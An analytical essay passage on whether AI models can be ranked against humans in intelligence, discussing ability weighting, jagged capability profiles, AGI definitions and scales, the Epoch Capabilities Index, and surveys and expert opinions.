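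The last two objections may be sound as philosophy, but they can't support the claim that people are better than models at any particular thing. If Searle is right, even a computer that cured every disease would understand nothing, so a person who failed every exam would still understand more. Anyone who uses "intelligence" to mean this kind of understanding can consistently say that every human is more intelligent than every model, but the word then doesn't help anyone decide whose diagnosis or proof to trust. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* shows how such a position could be more useful. It describes intelligence as an inner state that produces and resolves doubt in order to weigh evidence, and researchers can look for traces of that weighing.

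Teachers use "understanding" in a testable sense. A pupil understands fractions if she can explain them, use them in an unfamiliar problem, and notice and correct an absurd answer. Understanding of this kind comes in degrees and varies by topic. The 2024 models that subtracted the small kiwis could add, but they had little understanding of which details were irrelevant. In this sense, a lack of understanding eventually leads to worse performance, so a model that performed well on enough new and varied tasks would count as understanding them.

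## How uneven abilities can be ranked

Even perfectly accurate tests of a model and a person might not show which is more intelligent. The ranking is easy only if one is at least as good as the other at every ability and better at one or more. Neither current models nor people have that advantage. Claude Fable 5.2 can answer specialist questions in more fields than any person, but a new employee remembers what went wrong the day before, while the model forgets it unless the harness saved notes. Anyone who wants an overall ranking has to decide how much each ability counts.

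### An invented comparison

Suppose a model and a person take four tests, each scored out of 100.

| | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 95 | 50 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 55 |
| Reliability on long tasks | 40 | 70 |
| Learning from few examples | 20 | 80 |
| Average with equal weights | 61.25 | 63.75 |
| Average with knowledge and mathematics counted double | 71.7 | 60 |
| Weakest ability only | 20 | 50 |

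The person leads when all abilities are weighted equally, but the person and the model tie if knowledge and mathematics each count only 1.125 times as much as the other abilities. If knowledge and mathematics count double, the model is well ahead. The scores don't determine which weights are right.

A test's difficulty also affects how much it counts, even when the weights are equal. If a harder test of learning halved both scores, to 10 for the model and 40 for the person, the model would then lead by 58.75 to 53.75, although neither one's abilities had changed.

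If humans or models were better at every ability, they would rank first under any set of positive weights. When each side leads on some abilities, a tester can rank either one first by putting most of the weight on an ability where it leads. Definitions of intelligence often include weights. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simpler environments, and OpenAI's charter gives more weight to economically valuable work.

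Judging mainly by the weakest ability makes sense for jobs that need every ability. Suppose each score is the percentage chance of completing the part of a job that uses that ability, and the chances are independent. In a job that needs all four abilities, the person succeeds 15% of the time (0.50 × 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.80) and the model 7%. In a job that needs only knowledge and mathematics, the model succeeds about 86% of the time and the person 28%.

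### Jaggedness

Researchers call a profile of abilities jagged when it is so uneven that success on one task predicts little about success on a similar one. In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell explains that people who have one skill often have related skills, but that the same isn't true of models. They may summarize real books accurately and then summarize nonexistent ones just as confidently. She suspects the cause is that models learn by passively predicting text, with no body and no stake in the outcome. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

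*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence next to "holes" of high error. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

A model that ranks above others on one benchmark tends to rank above them on other benchmarks too, which seems to contradict the idea that models' abilities are uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, the median was still 0.68.

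Even if models rank in the same order on every test, their abilities can all be uneven by human standards. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 95 on an exam, and 5, 10 and 20 on learning a new game. Their ranks on the two tests correlate perfectly, but all three do much better on the exam than on the game, unlike a person who scores 50 on the exam and 80 on the game. Mitchell's examples come from similar questions within one benchmark, and correlations between whole benchmarks also reveal little about those.

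Some of the gaps are closing quickly. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported in March that the leading models scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored up to 62.7% with the standard harness. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has also risen sharply.

Models' ability to learn over days or weeks seems to be improving more slowly. Epoch AI had models play part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game, 10 or 30 times. One playthrough takes people two to four hours, and they may need dozens to master the game. Epoch AI gave the models the rulebook, a card database and a map, and told them to take notes and aim for a high score in the last fifth of their playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 hardly improved, and all stayed far below the expert human baseline of 20 points out of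 21.

Those three models are older than Astra, which may do better, though its success on the much shorter games in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee that. The gaps that have closed fastest already had benchmarks, which gave developers a target, so their closing is weak evidence about gaps that nobody has measured.

### A score for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score meant to cover the whole range of abilities. It is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by which test scores tend to correlate, and which underlies most modern intelligence tests. The score weights ten abilities at 10% each, and 100% means matching a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

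| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

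In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, and both are now old. The results also include no human scores. An ordinary graduate would probably score below 100%, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't show what share of adults the model would beat.

Neither model could store new memories, which the tests check with tasks such as recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day. Even a severe weakness in one such ability lowers the total score by at most 10 points, so a system that was perfect in everything else would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason and questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent.

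Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that long prompts and web searches hide weaknesses in memory without fixing them. That standard seems too strict for a comparison with people, who use notebooks and libraries. But they add that these workarounds fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. The *Earthborne Rangers* results support this point, since the models hardly learned even though they could take notes.

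AI Frontiers, in an article based on the same definition, names vision and continual learning as the largest remaining obstacles but considers both solvable.

### Penalizing the weakest ability

An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of averages that allow this to different degrees:

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1 ÷ *p*)

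Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores for the *n* abilities, and *p* sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak abilities count more, and when *p* is extremely negative, only the weakest one matters. When *p* is 0, a separate formula is needed, the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. In the invented comparison, the geometric mean is about 51 for the model and 63 for the person, a much wider gap than with the ordinary average.

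Fourati applies these averages to an earlier version of GPT-5's scores, which totaled 58%. GPT-5 gets 50 when *p* is 0.5, 16 when *p* is 0, and 0 when *p* is −1. Its average over the range from −1 to 1 is 24, and GPT-4's is 7.

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for storing memories with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1 point out of 100, which is still almost nothing, would raise the mean to nearly 40. Fourati also observes that the score of 24 is close to GPT-5's results on the second version of ARC-AGI, which are between about 10% and 18%. But that test measures one kind of reasoning, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

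Ranking people by their weakest ability gives absurd results in some cases. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing as a small child, then graduated from college and wrote several books. She would have scored zero for vision, and therefore zero overall. Fourati's argument that extreme imbalance limits a system is more convincing for memory, which nearly every long task requires, than for senses that other abilities can partly replace. A good rule would have to distinguish between these cases, which neither an average nor a minimum does.

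### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Google researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which *AGI Defined* summarizes. The scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, rather than with people picked at random, on mental tasks that include planning and judging one's own work. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that "competent AGI" has to match the 50th percentile of these adults and "expert AGI" the 90th, while a superintelligent system has to beat everyone.

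The rating depends on the level a system reaches on most tasks, so it may not reflect a severe weakness. If the model's scores in the invented comparison were percentiles among skilled adults, it would reach the 50th percentile on only two of the four tests and stay at the lowest general level, "emerging AGI". Raising its score for reliability on long tasks from 40 to 50 would make it competent, even if its learning score stayed at 20.

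Morris and colleagues rated the language models of 2023 as emerging AGI. Todd reports that a 2025 update gives the same rating, but the update predates the models of late 2026. No one can apply the scale precisely until there is an agreed set of tasks.

### A single index of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on 41 benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the same kind of curve as the Oxford thesis on construct validity, without the allowance for guessing:

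expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is again the sharpness of the curve. Software estimates all three together from published results. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked highest at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8).

The index does not record weaknesses separately. If a model does well on 40 benchmarks and terribly on one, the software lowers its *C* slightly and treats the rest of the shortfall as noise. An ability that no benchmark covers has no effect on *C*. The index can also understate a strength. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's warning that a specialized model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

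The formula also assumes that α is always positive, so a system with a higher *C* has a higher expected score on every benchmark. This is a reasonable approximation for models, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* confirms that one dimension fits the models' results very well.

A single score can describe a person's abilities very poorly. Epoch AI gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about colored grids (α = 0.21), and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks (α = 0.08). Suppose someone who can barely program solves 97% of the puzzles and scores 2% on WeirdML. No single *C* fits both results, because the first implies about 162, level with Claude Fable 5, and the second implies about 97, level with LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023.

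The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human baselines to the index anyway. It explains that a model at the human expert level on this scale matches experts' accuracy on particular closed-ended tasks, but doesn't necessarily exceed experts in every respect. The index is useful for tracking progress from one model to the next, but is a poor basis for ranking models against people.

### What researchers conclude

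Researchers have mostly been skeptical in surveys, but the surveys are old. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete answers from 303 researchers, mainly in language technology, machine learning and neuroscience. Of these, 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and 40% expected similar future systems to be. When asked which animals and machines on a list were intelligent, respondents chose language models less often than ants but more often than amoebas.

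More than 80% of respondents considered generalization, adaptability and reasoning part of intelligence. For each of the three, 54–59% said that current systems lacked it. While 56% of students agreed that the systems were intelligent, 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Respondents who aimed to build intelligent technology were also more likely to agree that the systems were intelligent. Another 86 people left the survey unfinished, many of them just before the part about what intelligence means.

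The answers date from November 2024 to January 2025, before almost all the achievements that now make the question pressing. Højer and colleagues also asked whether the systems were intelligent, not whether they were more intelligent than people.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is a forecast about a method, so a respondent could be right about it and still misjudge how capable the next models would be.

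More recent opinions come from individuals, many of them reacting to Greg Brockman's September 2026 remark about the "AGI era". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales says he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human mental abilities. He expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such a failure would prove Brockman wrong only if AGI requires every human ability.

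Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She doesn't believe that Astra has reached AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge by. Her reason supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can tell whether it has.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so he is not a neutral judge. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, as replying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester also criticizes Marcus, who helped write the ten-ability definition, for then turning to a list of ten requirements from a bet. Several of those requirements seem to Forrester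 closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, helped write both the universal intelligence formula and the Levels of AGI paper. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports his provisional estimate. Legg has used "minimal AGI" for an agent that can do at least the mental tasks people typically can, so an agent's weakest ability determines whether it qualifies. His estimate suggests that he doesn't think current models qualify yet.

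Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human mental abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and checking whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Success in this test would be strong evidence that a model can work out what kind of theory is needed, as Einstein had to. Proving a known conjecture does not require that ability. The test would be hard to run, though, because developers would have to exclude every later text that hints at the answer, and text from before 1912 is scarce compared with the trillions of words that models normally learn from.

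If a model failed to derive general relativity from what was known in 1911, that would show little, because almost every physicist alive then failed too. Success wouldn't establish the full range of abilities either, since a model with uneven abilities might succeed and still forget a grocery list.

### Whether the comparison makes sense

Mitchell describes some scholars' view that language models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which give people access to what others have learned. These scholars think that asking whether models are more intelligent than humans is the wrong question. A library, for example, contains more knowledge than any of its readers, but people don't compare its intelligence with theirs.

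Mitchell partly blames the field's name for the practice of giving computers IQ tests. In the 1950s, John McCarthy wanted to call the field "artificial intelligence", while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing". If their name had been adopted, such tests might have seemed odd, but they seem natural now that chatbots converse fluently and call themselves "I".

The comparison with a library fits the base network and its store of text fairly well. It fits an agent less well, because an agent can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game or complete a freelance project, which a library can't do. Something can also be both a cultural technology and intelligent, just as a teacher can pass on what earlier generations learned and still be intelligent.

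Another objection is that human intelligence is social, so a lone person is the wrong standard. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success more to knowledge accumulated over generations than to individual cleverness. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it in the way that makes it safe. Their intelligence did not save them, because they lacked knowledge that no one works out alone in a few weeks.

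On this view, comparing a model with one person means comparing the recorded knowledge of millions of people with a small part of it. That is a good reason to compare models with teams as well, and to let people use books and consult colleagues. Comparison is still possible, since researchers could give the same project to a team of engineers and a group of agents.

People also have to choose between models and humans. A hospital has to decide which reads a scan first, and a company has to decide which checks a contract. Mitchell accepts this and considers studying models' abilities crucial for deciding what to trust them with. These decisions require comparisons on particular tasks, and an overall ranking can mislead whoever is deciding.

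Suppose a person gets 75% of an office's tasks right, whatever the task. A model gets 80% right on average, with 100% on half of the tasks and 60% on the other half. A manager who knows only the averages would give every task to the model and get 80% right. A manager who can tell the two kinds of task apart would give the model the first half and the person the second, and get 87.5% right. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* makes the related point that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if nobody can tell where it is reliable.

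The calculation assumes that the manager can separate the tasks cleanly. Mitchell doubts that most jobs allow this, because people also have to understand how the tasks affect one another and adapt when something changes. If the person's half depends on the model's half, even a rare error by the model could spoil work that the person did correctly.
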